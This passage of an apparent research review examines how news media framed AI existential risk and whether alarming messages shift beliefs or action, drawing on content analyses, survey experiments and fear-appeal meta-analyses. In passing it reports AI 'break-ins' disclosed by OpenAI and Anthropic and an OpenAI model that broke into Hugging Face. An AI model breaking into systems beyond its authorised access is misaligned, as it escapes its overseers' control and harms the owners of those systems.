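In British coverage of generative AI in 2023, by contrast, existential threat and misinformation were the two leading concerns. For *A Model of Frame Categories for Analyzing Media Discourse of Emerging Technologies*, Graves-Sandriman (2026) collected 240 articles published between 13 March and 31 December 2023. She read 20 closely, searched all of them for more than 200 words and phrases, and checked each hit in context. Words such as "revolution", "transform" and "breakthrough" appeared in 63.8% of the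 articles. Positive words outnumbered negative ones, even though the articles paid more attention to concerns than to benefits. Her sample probably understates talk of extinction, because it leaves out stories about AI wiping out humanity that don't mention "generative AI" or a variant in the headline or opening lines.

Paganoni and Becerra (2026), in *Reframing Datafication*, studied the stories that journalists tell about AI instead of counting risks. They ran topic models on 836 English-language and 826 Spanish-language articles about big data and AI, the latest from July 2024, and grouped the 20 topics in each language into six narratives. One narrative, "AI versus human", had similar weight in both languages. It combines articles about "risks of extinction" with articles about whether a machine can match human intelligence, so its weight doesn't show how common extinction stories are.

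Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, analyzed a much larger sample of 371,312 newspaper articles from January 2018 to June 2024 and 1.39 million posts by verified Twitter accounts. Their program represented each word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it, then searched for clusters of related words, which they call atomic frames. They labelled two of the newspaper frames "Dystopia" and "X-risk Campaigns" (x-risk is short for existential risk), and one of the Twitter frames "Existential Risk". The words closest to "X-risk Campaigns" include "doomsday" but also "autonomous weapons", so the frame mixes talk of extinction with the campaign against killer robots. Such a frame shows that journalists have a distinct vocabulary for the subject, but not that they use it often.

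João Magalhães of the University of Manchester and Rik Smit of the University of Groningen read AI coverage in *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* reports that they found a recurring message of "open-ended technological inevitability", in which AI will transform the world whatever anyone does, but nobody knows how. They call the coverage a "mediated technological drama", in which governments, companies, experts and citizens struggle for power and journalists take part as well as report. All three newspapers commonly compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate impacts. On this account, catastrophe is a familiar comparison in stories mainly about something else, which fits the low counts.

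| Study | Articles | Period | Method | Catastrophic risk in the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicsek and colleagues | 208 from three US dailies | July 2021–June 2022 | Three human coders | In only a few articles |
| Allaham and colleagues, 27 countries | 16,312 that reported harms | January 2022–October 2024 | GPT-4o, checked against 1,060 hand-sorted harms | 7.2% of articles |
| Allaham and colleagues, six countries | 12,385 that reported harms | January 2022–October 2024 | GPT-4o, checked against 300 hand-sorted harms | Part of a wider safety domain |
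| Graves-Sandriman | 240 from Britain, on generative AI | March–December 2023 | Word searches and close reading | One of the two leading concerns |
| University of Manchester | AI coverage in three newspapers | June 2020–September 2023 | Analysis of discourse | Comparisons with nuclear weapons and climate |
| Paganoni and Becerra | 836 English, 826 Spanish | October 2019–July 2024 (Spanish from December 2020) | Topic models and close reading | Part of one narrative out of six |
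| Anthis and colleagues | 371,312, mostly read by program | January 2018–June 2024 | Clusters of related words | Several distinct frames |

### Political leaning and region

In the 27-country sample, right-biased outlets reported existential risk somewhat more often than left-biased outlets, in 9.1% of their articles on AI harms compared with 6.8%. The bias ratings come from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades news organisations. The gap was widest in Oceania, where the figure for right-biased outlets was 23.1%, but that figure is based on very few articles.

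American outlets also differed in what they meant by an unsafe system. Allaham and colleagues found that right-biased outlets wrote about dangerous capabilities that could end in "some sort of existential catastrophe", while left-biased outlets wrote about weak capabilities, such as ChatGPT's "crude guardrails". They support this contrast with examples rather than counts, and only 5.8% of the 7,893 American articles (about 460) came from right-biased outlets. Extinction wasn't these outlets' main worry. Misuse of AI appeared in 43.1% of their articles, often as complaints that the government wanted to make AI "woke".

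This tilt did not carry over directly to the public. By September 2026, liberals were much more likely than conservatives to tell YouGov that they feared AI would end humanity. Left-leaning outlets may have changed their coverage after 2024, or people may have followed politicians, including a Republican president who called the risk a hoax.

Regional differences were small. Existential risk appeared in 9.0% of European articles on AI harms and 6.7% of North American ones, and African outlets reported it least. North American journalists are no less wary of AI in general. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026), which compares news from several world regions, found that they stress caution more than innovation or collaboration, though their concerns seem to be mainly about harms other than extinction.

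### The argument over a doomsday panic

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a writer on technology and the media, argues in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* that there is a panic over AI. She cites the June 2023 cover of *TIME*, which read "THE END OF HUMANITY" with the letters A and I highlighted, and a headline about "Evil Superhuman AI Robots" rising up "Like the Terminator". She also cites an analysis of British headlines from early 2023, in which only 13% concerned helpful or other positive uses of AI, and a Columbia University study that found extreme utopian and dystopian depictions in early coverage of ChatGPT. She thinks the dystopian depictions have far outweighed the utopian ones.

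The 13% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because a headline that isn't positive may be about exam cheating, lost jobs or a company's quarterly results rather than catastrophe. Weiss-Blatt makes a better argument with readership figures. Steve Rose of *The Guardian* reported that the newspaper's article on worst-case scenarios had five times as many readers as its companion article on best-case ones. Ian Hogarth's essay on "God-like AI", which warned that AI could destroy the human race, was the most-read story on the *Financial Times* website the day it appeared.

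A rare subject can seem common if the articles about it are widely read. Suppose 3 of every 100 AI articles mention extinction, and each has five times as many readers as each of the others. Extinction articles would account for 15 of every 112 readings, or about 13%. The factor of five comes from a single pair of articles, so the real figure could be quite different. The calculation also leaves out people who see only the cover on a news-stand or the headline on a phone.

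Timing matters as much, because the 27-country figure is an average over 34 months and could conceal a short burst of coverage. Eleven of those months came before ChatGPT's release, while the open letter, the extinction statement and the *TIME* cover all appeared between March and June 2023. If existential risk had appeared in 25% of articles on AI harms in May and June 2023 and in 6% in every other month, the average would be 7.1%, assuming equal numbers of articles each month. That is almost exactly what Allaham and colleagues found, and they published no monthly figures that would confirm or rule out such a burst.

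Headlines can also give a different impression from the articles beneath them. Vicsek and colleagues note that so many articles appeared after ChatGPT's release that most researchers analysed only headlines or parts of the text. Some found more emphasis on risk than before, while one found that positive coverage still dominated. Editors have only a few words in a headline to attract readers, and "extinction" does that better than details of model evaluations.

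Weiss-Blatt quotes Nicholas Diakopoulos, a communication scholar at Northwestern University, on "the Hollywood-ification of the public's understanding of AI". He also co-authored the 27-country study, which concluded that journalists focus more on present, tangible harms than on the dangers of superintelligence. The two views are compatible, since a few spectacular stories can shape the public's impression of AI even if the average story does not.

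Counting articles can't fully settle whether the coverage amounts to panic, because "panic" means alarm out of proportion to the danger. Weiss-Blatt considers the extinction scenarios "riddled with holes", so for her even a few uncritical front pages are too many. Someone who shares Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction within ten years could think that 3% of articles is too few.

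### Science-fiction words and pictures

Science fiction gives journalists a ready-made picture of AI catastrophe. Benj Edwards, who covers AI for the technology site *Ars Technica*, told Weiss-Blatt that everyone has grown up with stories of AI taking over the world and so expects it to happen. The Terminator headline is an extreme example of this influence, and probably an unusual one, judging by the counts of text. Even the terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" were almost absent from the 2021–2022 sample from three US dailies, and when they did appear, journalists tended to criticise them as unrealistic.

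Writers don't always use science fiction to frighten readers. One of the few grand claims in the same sample was that "our dreams and science fiction are becoming a reality", which the writer meant as praise. Many other references come from the arts pages. Anthis and colleagues found a newspaper frame that they labelled "Sci-fi Books", whose closest words include "novels", "bestselling" and "Isaac Asimov", and a Twitter frame for science-fiction films, whose closest words include "robocop" and "terminator". A simple count of Terminator mentions would therefore include film reviews and fan talk along with warnings. Kimon Kieslich, another author of the 27-country study, co-wrote a 2022 report on German coverage titled *Everything, but hardly any science fiction*, though that too predates ChatGPT.

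The pictures that accompany news about AI may be more alarming than the text. Better Images of AI, a non-profit project that offers free alternatives to the usual stock images, objects to humanoid robots, glowing brains and streams of blue code. Its organisers argue that such images give people false expectations of the technology and hide the humans who build and control it. A sober article about a chatbot can appear under a picture of a red-eyed metal skull, and readers who scroll past may see only the picture.

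Studies of article text can't show how often pictures dramatise alarm, and critics of these images currently argue from examples. Graves-Sandriman used a newspaper database that stores only text, and she names the missing pictures as a limitation of her research. The two international studies also gave GPT-4o only the articles' text. To measure how often it happens, researchers would have to save each page as readers saw it and code the image separately from the headline and the text.

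### Whom journalists quote

Journalists who write about AI rely heavily on people who make it. Of the 208 articles that Vicsek and colleagues studied, 155 cited someone from a business and 134 cited an expert from outside business. Only 35 cited a politician or official, 32 a former company employee and 8 an activist. Of the articles that cited only people with a stake in the product under discussion, 71% emphasised its benefits, compared with 12% of those that cited no such person. This doesn't prove that the sources changed the journalists' minds, because a reporter planning a favourable product story will naturally call the company.

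Coverage that relies on business sources tends to be positive about AI, but stories about extinction are an exception. Paganoni and Becerra found that the leaders of big technology companies often shape the story of AI as a threat to humanity. Articles contrast warnings from Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the late physicist Stephen Hawking with the views of Bill Gates and other executives. Paganoni and Becerra suggest that even the 2023 open letter arguably served the industry, as a push for companies to regulate themselves. This is their interpretation of the text, and they did not study the signatories to test it.

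Weiss-Blatt also thinks that reporters leave out the interests behind the warnings, but she means different interests. She traces the warnings to two overlapping movements: rationalism, which grew out of online forums about better reasoning, and effective altruism, whose followers try to give money where it does the most good. She writes that three rich donors financed the spread of hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk from AI, and that reporters seldom mention the donors. She wants journalists to state who is giving a warning, which ideas shaped it and who pays for the work. Reporting this information would also reveal the commercial interests that concern Paganoni and Becerra.

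Critics also say that journalists leave out some voices. Magalhães argues that newspapers have served the big technology companies by presenting AI as inevitable, and that they should have given more space to people who call for radical resistance to it. Horvathova's London School of Economics thesis, *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, set out to identify who promotes the existential-threat story in British news and whose voices are missing. Both studies analyse discourse, so they are better evidence of which voices dominate than of their exact share of coverage.

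In the 2021–2022 sample, 56% of the articles that cited former employees emphasised costs, nearly twice the share for articles that cited people from business. One such former employee is Timnit Gebru, who lost her post as co-lead of Google's ethical AI team and objected to AI's present harms. Coxon's resignation in September 2026 gave reporters another insider who no longer needed to please his employer, but he warned about extinction.

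### Coverage since 2024

By 2025 alarm about AI seemed to have eased. Weiss-Blatt wrote that over the previous year AI had come to look less like a threat and more like an opportunity, and that people who had warned of extinction now spoke of national security instead. Danish business coverage fits this description. The Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026) classed 47% of 498 hand-coded articles as positive and 32% as neutral. But the sample included only articles about AI in Danish companies, where few journalists would discuss human extinction in any year, so the result doesn't show that extinction stories had become rarer.

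Overall AI coverage stayed high. Simon's *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0* found that AI appeared in about 10% of stories from more than 1,600 English-language news outlets from January 2025 to June 2026, compared with about 2% for climate change. If just under 3% of AI stories still mentioned existential risk, as in the earlier sample, roughly one news story in 350 would mention it. A regular news reader would then come across the idea every few weeks, even in a quiet period.

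The newspaper counts in the table stop in October 2024 at the latest, and Simon's stops in June 2026, so none covers the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July or the warnings of September. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), published the day after Coxon's resignation, described an "online panic" among millions of people who had just learned that AI researchers routinely estimate the chance of human extinction.

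A new count by the same method would probably give a higher figure, partly because it might include reports of incidents as well as warnings. Allaham and colleagues' existential category includes loss of control that leads to cyber conflict, so GPT-4o might well place reports of the July break-ins there even if the journalists never mentioned extinction. Researchers would need to code events and predictions separately to find out whether journalists had become more alarmed or just had more incidents to report.

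## Do alarming reports about AI change what people believe?

Researchers have given thousands of people headlines, articles, videos or talks about the dangers of AI and then asked about their beliefs. In most of these studies, people came away seeing AI as more dangerous, usually by a modest amount. Researchers have also tested the distraction hypothesis, which predicts that such warnings make people worry less about AI's present harms.

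### The distraction hypothesis

In 2023 the editors of the science journal Nature urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, which disputes the editorial, also quotes a Washington Post article from the following week in which critics complained that people worried about extinction obsess over one kind of catastrophe "to the exclusion of many others". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the British House of Lords also warned that fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems such as cyber attacks and disinformation. The Lords thought these fears exaggerated but didn't rule out a catastrophe.

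The complaint that dramatic stories about AI distract from other risks is older than ChatGPT. In an interview for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a scholar in the arts and humanities said that the wonderful stories in books on superintelligence make the subject easy to talk about, but that the greatest risk may lie elsewhere. The complaint has also outlasted the first wave of warnings. *WHO and artificial intelligence*, a November 2025 paper on global health, lists distraction from current harms among the standing criticisms of such stories.

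Some of these critics argue that people can only worry so much, so a story about extinction should leave readers less worried about deepfakes or biased hiring software. Others are concerned about institutions. For example, a parliament with limited time for AI may hold a hearing on runaway machines instead of one on deepfakes. A survey experiment can test the effect on readers, but it provides very little evidence about the effect on parliaments.

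### Three experiments with headlines

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the main test of how such narratives affect readers' beliefs. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments in 2024. They recruited 10,800 people through Prolific, a company that pays volunteers to take part in studies: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice.

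In each experiment, Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned people to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines, one group about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, one about its present harms and one about its benefits. The control group read none. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

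Everyone then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits. In February, the researchers asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem, a measure they called capability. They later suspected that this wording mixed up how probable a harm is with how bad it would be, so in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years (likelihood) and how significant its effects would be if it happened (impact). In June they asked about capability, likelihood and impact.

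The two researchers had preregistered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, recording their predictions before collecting the data so they couldn't pick out a convenient result afterwards. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05. If none of the headlines had any effect, three or four of the 69 tests would still fall below 0.05 by chance, so the adjusted p-values in the table apply a stricter standard.

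| What people rated after reading about extinction | Experiment (2024) | Scale | Change from control group | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
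| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe. In both February and June, ratings rose by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, or 6% to 7% of the scale's range. On the ten-point version, the rise was about 3% of the range and could have been due to chance after the researchers adjusted for the number of tests.

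Concern about present harms did not fall consistently. Six of the seven estimates are positive, though only February's is clearly distinguishable from chance. If anything, reading about extinction made people slightly more wary of AI in general.

The one sign of distraction is the May result for impact. People who had read about extinction rated the consequences of present harms 0.42 points lower than the control group did, with an adjusted p-value just above 0.05. In June the estimate was slightly positive. Its unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a margin of error of nearly 0.3 points, so the true effect could still be a fall of up to about 0.2 points. The two experiments differed in ways that could matter. Half of the May respondents were British, and each May respondent rated one randomly chosen statement about present harms, whereas the June respondents rated all of them. A simple average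 of the two estimates is a fall of about 0.16 points, less than 2% of the scale, which would be hard to notice in public debate.

In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi summed up the findings by saying that people are "much more worried" about present risks than about future catastrophes. The three main measures don't quite show this, because none of them measured worry. People thought present harms more likely and thought AI more capable of causing them, but they gave both kinds of harm similar scores for impact. The scale may partly explain this similarity, since a respondent who gives mass unemployment an 8 can rate the end of humanity only two points higher.

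### Distraction outside the survey

Warnings of extinction could still crowd out other concerns in ways the study didn't test. Respondents saw five headlines once and answered in the same sitting, so the results don't show what happens after a month, or after the hundreds of headlines a regular reader saw in September 2026. Each group also read about only one subject, whereas a real news page covers several and readers choose what to click. The study also didn't test whether such warnings affect which stories editors put on the front page or which bills legislators debate.

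*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on human-like descriptions of AI, accepts that the Zurich result weighs against a simple form of the hypothesis about individuals, but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulation. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can create a "visibility gap" around harms that researchers have already documented.

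*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this broader argument into three steps. The critic must show that some effect exists, such as a surge of hype and investment in AI, that talk of extinction caused it, and that it draws attention from present harms. The second step is hard to establish for investment, because the release of ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the fear. The argument looks stronger for technology executives who resist regulation and recommend that companies regulate themselves, since they could well delay action on present harms, though they can resist regulation without mentioning extinction.

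Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for criticising AI hype, has publicly given up the argument that warnings of extinction distract from AI's present harms. He now thinks it is wrong about institutions as well as individuals. He says that campaigners on the two issues, though generally unwilling to work together, have often benefited from each other's efforts since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. This is one informed observer's judgement, and testing it properly would require comparing hearings, grants and laws over time.

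Some campaigners now combine present harms and future catastrophe in one message. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that a consultancy held in July and August 2026 with conservative and liberal men and women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial to show their reaction as they hear a message. The message that worked with all four groups began with jobs, data centres and harm to children, went on to the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face, and ended with future catastrophe. Focus groups are small, and reactions to a message may not last or change what people believe.

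### Whole articles

Headlines contain very little argument, but an experiment published in Science Communication in 2025 used whole articles. In May 2024 the researchers surveyed 3,165 Americans from an online panel matched to the census by age, gender, education, region and race. A control group read only a brief definition of AI. A second group also read a 426-word mock news article on AI's benefits, and a third read a 405-word one on its risks. Both articles covered the same everyday subjects, such as health care, jobs, public safety and schools, so the experiment tested alarm about AI in general rather than about extinction.

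On scales from 1 to 7, the risk article lowered people's expectations of AI's effects on daily life by 0.80 points, and the benefits article raised them by 0.40. Support for further development of AI fell by 0.67 points after the risk article and rose by 0.24 after the benefits article. Only the risk article changed views of regulation, increasing support for it by 0.21 points. It also affected views beyond AI, reducing people's faith that science solves problems.

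A shift of 0.80 is 13% of the scale, about twice the shift from the Zurich headlines on their own measure. Part of it may come from the researchers' decision to remove anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The control group had no article to read and ended up with 1,330 people, compared with 829 and 877 in the other two groups. Patient readers may differ from everyone else in their views of AI, in which case the comparison with the control group is no longer quite random. The comparison between the two articles is safer because both sets of readers passed the same filter. The gap between them was 1.20 points, a fifth of the scale.

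The length of a warning seems to matter. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, a 2021 experiment, tested messages of a single sentence. Support for developing AI was 58% among people who read neither message, 59% among those told that AI could improve lives, and 55% among those told that it could "spell the end of humanity". Pictures of menacing film robots did not change opinion. This is some evidence against the idea that lurid illustrations are the main reason alarming coverage turns people against AI, though participants saw the pictures in a survey and not beside a news story.

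*Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* reports two German experiments from 2026 on how framing affects trust in AI. People who read an article presenting AI as progress trusted AI more than people who read about its risks. When participants talked to a chatbot instead, the optimistic framing increased trust only indirectly, by reducing fear.

### An hour of argument at Harvard

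*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) measured what an audience believed before and after a public event at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as the possibility that language models are easier to align because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

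Of about 180 people present, 129 answered the survey beforehand and 113 afterwards, and the researchers could match both sets of answers for 89 people. The main question was how likely AI would be to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, if companies developed it largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven probability ranges, from under 5% to above 95%, and the researchers used the midpoint of each range in their calculations.

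The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, but the average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, because 54 of the 89 people chose the same range both times. Twenty-nine moved up and six moved down. The average describes the event's effect better, since the ranges in the middle of the scale are 20 points wide and the median can jump 20 points when a few people change ranges.

| How much people said they had already heard | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
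|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers' estimates changed the most. All four groups started with similar estimates, so the gap between newcomers and experts opened during the event. The drop in experts' estimates is based on just two people. The researchers also asked about familiarity only after the event, when an hour of new arguments may have made some people feel they had known less than they thought. Average confidence rose too, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. The share strongly agreeing that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

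The audience was unusual. Its members had chosen to spend an evening on a book whose title predicts everyone's death, and their average estimate beforehand was three times the 16.2% average among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. There was no control group, so we don't know how estimates would have changed after a lecture on another subject. People who had just listened to Soares may also have felt some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous poll. Soares, the main speaker, co-wrote the paper, and his co-author also took part in the event. Other researchers could repeat the survey at events where the speaker argues that the danger is small.

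Specialists' views also showed only minor, inconclusive changes in an experiment that did include a comparison text, perhaps because people who have spent years on a subject have usually met the arguments already. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), researchers randomly gave AI experts one of four readings: a summary of the alignment problem by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a vivid near-future scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, an older warning by Bill Joy focused on other technologies, or a magazine article that did not mention extinction.

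### Films, videos and books

Campaigners have spent heavily on video. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that all the videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, an advocacy group, drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. A single video that it paid another creator to make drew 1.6 million, and an episode of the popular science programme SciShow that it sponsored drew 1.8 million. Established creators can therefore reach people who would never look up an AI safety group, but view counts don't measure what viewers believed afterwards or how many watched to the end.

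Film audiences have been studied even less. The documentary *The AI Doc* opened in March 2026 (Tallerico, 2026) and moves between hope and alarm. Dartmouth's *AI's Future Depends on Today's Choices* (2026) describes a well-attended screening at the college, followed by a discussion, but nobody there surveyed the audience's beliefs. There seems to be no published study of the film's viewers, or of people who read Soares's book rather than hearing him speak about it.

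The best figures on video come from a small older study of 500 American and Dutch adults, in which ten groups of 50 each read an article or watched a video about human extinction from AI. On average, people's estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos raised awareness more than articles did. The groups were too small to show much about why one video worked better than another.

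In a pilot study, Noah C. Wilson gave people a three-minute explainer on superintelligence, and 52% reported becoming moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risk. This is weaker evidence because it relies on people's own accounts of how much the text changed their views.

### Small shifts, large shifts and the following year

A few headlines produced a quarter-point rise on a five-point scale, while the Harvard event moved newcomers by 12 percentage points and the median by 20. As a share of the scale, however, the average shifts were similar, at 6% or 7% for the headlines and about 6% for the Harvard event. The comparison is crude, since a rating of AI's capability isn't a probability, but the hour of argument was not obviously more powerful for the audience as a whole.

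A talk was probably more persuasive than a headline for newcomers. A headline tells a reader that somebody is worried, while a talk gives reasons, and a discussion lets the speaker answer the objection that would otherwise have stopped the listener from agreeing. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) supports this with experiments on ordinary political issues, in which British adults changed their minds more after a conversation with a chatbot than after reading a 200-word message. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that champion debaters moved strangers by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale in written conversations on British policy issues, and that chatbots moved them further. The debaters' 8 points are more impressive than the average shift at Harvard because the strangers hadn't chosen to come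 and hear them.

Most of a gain like this fades. A month after the chatbot conversations in the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained. If beliefs about AI fade at the same rate, a 6-point rise would shrink to between 2 and 3 points. When Hackenburg and colleagues went back to their participants after five to ten months, they could no longer detect the effect of the human persuaders. Changes in views on AI extinction may last longer, because fewer people held a settled opinion beforehand, or they may fade faster, because little in daily life brings the subject to mind. Researchers haven't followed the same people for long enough to tell.

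Opposing messages can also weaken a report's effect. Nyhan, Porter and Wood (2022), in *Time and skeptical opinion content erode the effects of science coverage*, surveyed Americans in four waves and varied what they read about climate change. Science coverage made people's beliefs more accurate, but the improvement faded with time and was also reduced by sceptical opinion articles. A newspaper reader may see an AI researcher's warning one week and a column calling it nonsense the next. The Zurich respondents, by contrast, answered before anyone had replied to the headlines.

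Jiang, Schwarz and colleagues (2024), in *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, found that people rated a claim as more true when they had seen it before, even when it contradicted what they already believed. By that mechanism, the claim that AI could kill everyone should become more credible each time people hear it, but so should the claim that the danger is a hoax. An experiment with a single exposure can't predict which claim will gain more, because that would depend on how often people hear each.

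Other events during the year could also change the Harvard audience's views. A follow-up survey could not separate their effects from those of the evening itself unless the researchers also followed a comparable group of people who had stayed at home.

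## Do alarming messages lead people to act?

A person who has come to see AI as more dangerous may still do nothing about it. After the Harvard event, 96% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but Kestin and Soares asked about beliefs, not about petitions, letters, donations or votes. Few AI studies record such actions. Health campaigners have much more experience of trying to frighten people into, for example, giving up smoking or getting vaccinated, and psychologists have tested such messages in hundreds of experiments.

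### Threat and efficacy

In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model, now one of the most widely used theories of fear appeals. In her account, people who hear a frightening message first judge how severe the threatened harm is and how likely they are to suffer it. If the threat seems trivial or remote, they lose interest. If it frightens them, they then judge whether the recommended action works (response efficacy) and whether they can carry it out (self-efficacy).

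People who feel threatened and see a workable remedy try to control the danger, usually by doing what the message recommends. If they see no remedy, they try to control their fear instead, and may avoid the subject, deny the risk or dismiss the message as manipulation. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy*, a trial of messages about heavy drinking, describes fear control as reactance, in which people push back against a message instead of acting on it.

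Suppose a voter reads a post that warns only that AI may kill everyone within ten years. The threat is extreme and includes the reader, but the post doesn't suggest anything to do about it. The reader can't shut down a data centre, and giving up a chatbot won't stop a company from training its next model. Witte's model predicts that many frightened readers will scroll on, decide that the author is exaggerating, or conclude that nobody could prevent the catastrophe.

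According to SmarterArticles, legislators Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. If the post also mentioned this bill and gave readers their representative's phone number and a sentence to say, self-efficacy would be high, because almost anyone can make a two-minute call. Response efficacy would still be doubtful, because the reader would have to believe that the call could sway the representative, that Congress could pass the bill, that a president who calls the risk a hoax would sign it, and that other countries would follow. A reader who gave each of these four steps an even chance would put the chance of all four at one in sixteen.

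Participants in focus groups that Engagious held in summer 2026 had similar doubts. Some conservative men worried that nothing would restrain China if the United States restrained itself, and most of them supported a binding international agreement. Some liberals expected companies to break the rules or the government to enforce them badly. "Who's regulating the regulators?" one woman asked. Naming a bill may therefore increase people's sense of efficacy only if they think the bill would work.

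AI also differs from the health risks that fear-appeal researchers usually study. A smoker who quits protects their own lungs whether or not anyone else quits, but someone who calls a representative about AI gets no more protection than a neighbour who didn't, and a single call rarely decides anything. Even when a message is well designed, people are tempted to leave the work to others.

### What fear appeals achieve in experiments

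Health campaigners have long disagreed about whether frightening people works. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* notes that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours fear appeals, while the Drug Free Action Alliance, an American prevention group, considers them ineffective. Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015) tested the competing theories in *Appealing to Fear*, a meta-analysis that averaged results from 127 articles covering 248 samples and 27,372 people. Each study compared people who saw a fear appeal with people who saw a less frightening message or none.

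Fear appeals had an average effect of *d* = 0.29 on attitudes, intentions and behaviour, so the average person who saw one scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group. The effect varied with the content of the message.

| What the message did | Average effect (*d*) | 95% confidence interval | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave assurance that the remedy works or that people can carry it out | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 | 92 |
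| Gave no such assurance | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 | 154 |
| Recommended a one-time action | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 | 82 |
| Recommended a repeated action | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 | 166 |
| Stressed only how severe the harm is | 0.23 | 0.13 to 0.33 | 125 |
| Stressed only the reader's own risk | 0.43 | 0.08 to 0.79 | 20 |
| Stressed both severity and the reader's own risk | 0.39 | 0.28 to 0.50 | 78 |

These results support a weak version of Witte's theory. Efficacy statements were associated with roughly twice the effect, but messages without them still helped on average, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. On this evidence, a warning that AI may kill everyone should do a little good by itself, and more if it includes the bill and the telephone number.

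Making a frightening message more frightening seems to add little to its effect. Across 21 samples that compared highly frightening messages with moderately frightening ones, the average difference in effect was −0.05. The interval around that figure ran from −0.34 to 0.24, so a modest difference in either direction is possible. If the finding holds for AI, a highly frightening warning would have about the same effect as a moderately frightening one.

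Warnings of extinction mostly stress severity, which may be a weakness. Severe but impersonal messages had no clear effect on behaviour (interval −0.08 to 0.42), but messages that also stressed the reader's own risk did (0.24 to 0.63). In one breast-cancer experiment, the impersonal version stated that one woman in fourteen would develop the disease, and the personal version added "You also run that risk!" People who warn of extinction seldom address the reader so directly, perhaps because they think "everyone" already includes the reader.

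These comparisons are correlational, because Tannenbaum and colleagues compared studies with efficacy statements to studies without them, and the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as subject or audience. Most of the experiments concerned personal safety and health, such as driving, smoking and infectious disease. Only 13 samples were about the environment or society. Their average effect was 0.24, with a confidence interval that barely excluded zero.

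Fear also seems to change attitudes more easily than behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviews 54 articles, most of them from 2020 or later, and finds generally favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies checked whether people got vaccinated. In that study, Sato and Takasaki showed people a flipchart about tetanus with or without a fear appeal, and about the same share of each group got the vaccine.

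### Which warnings about AI do people find most motivating?

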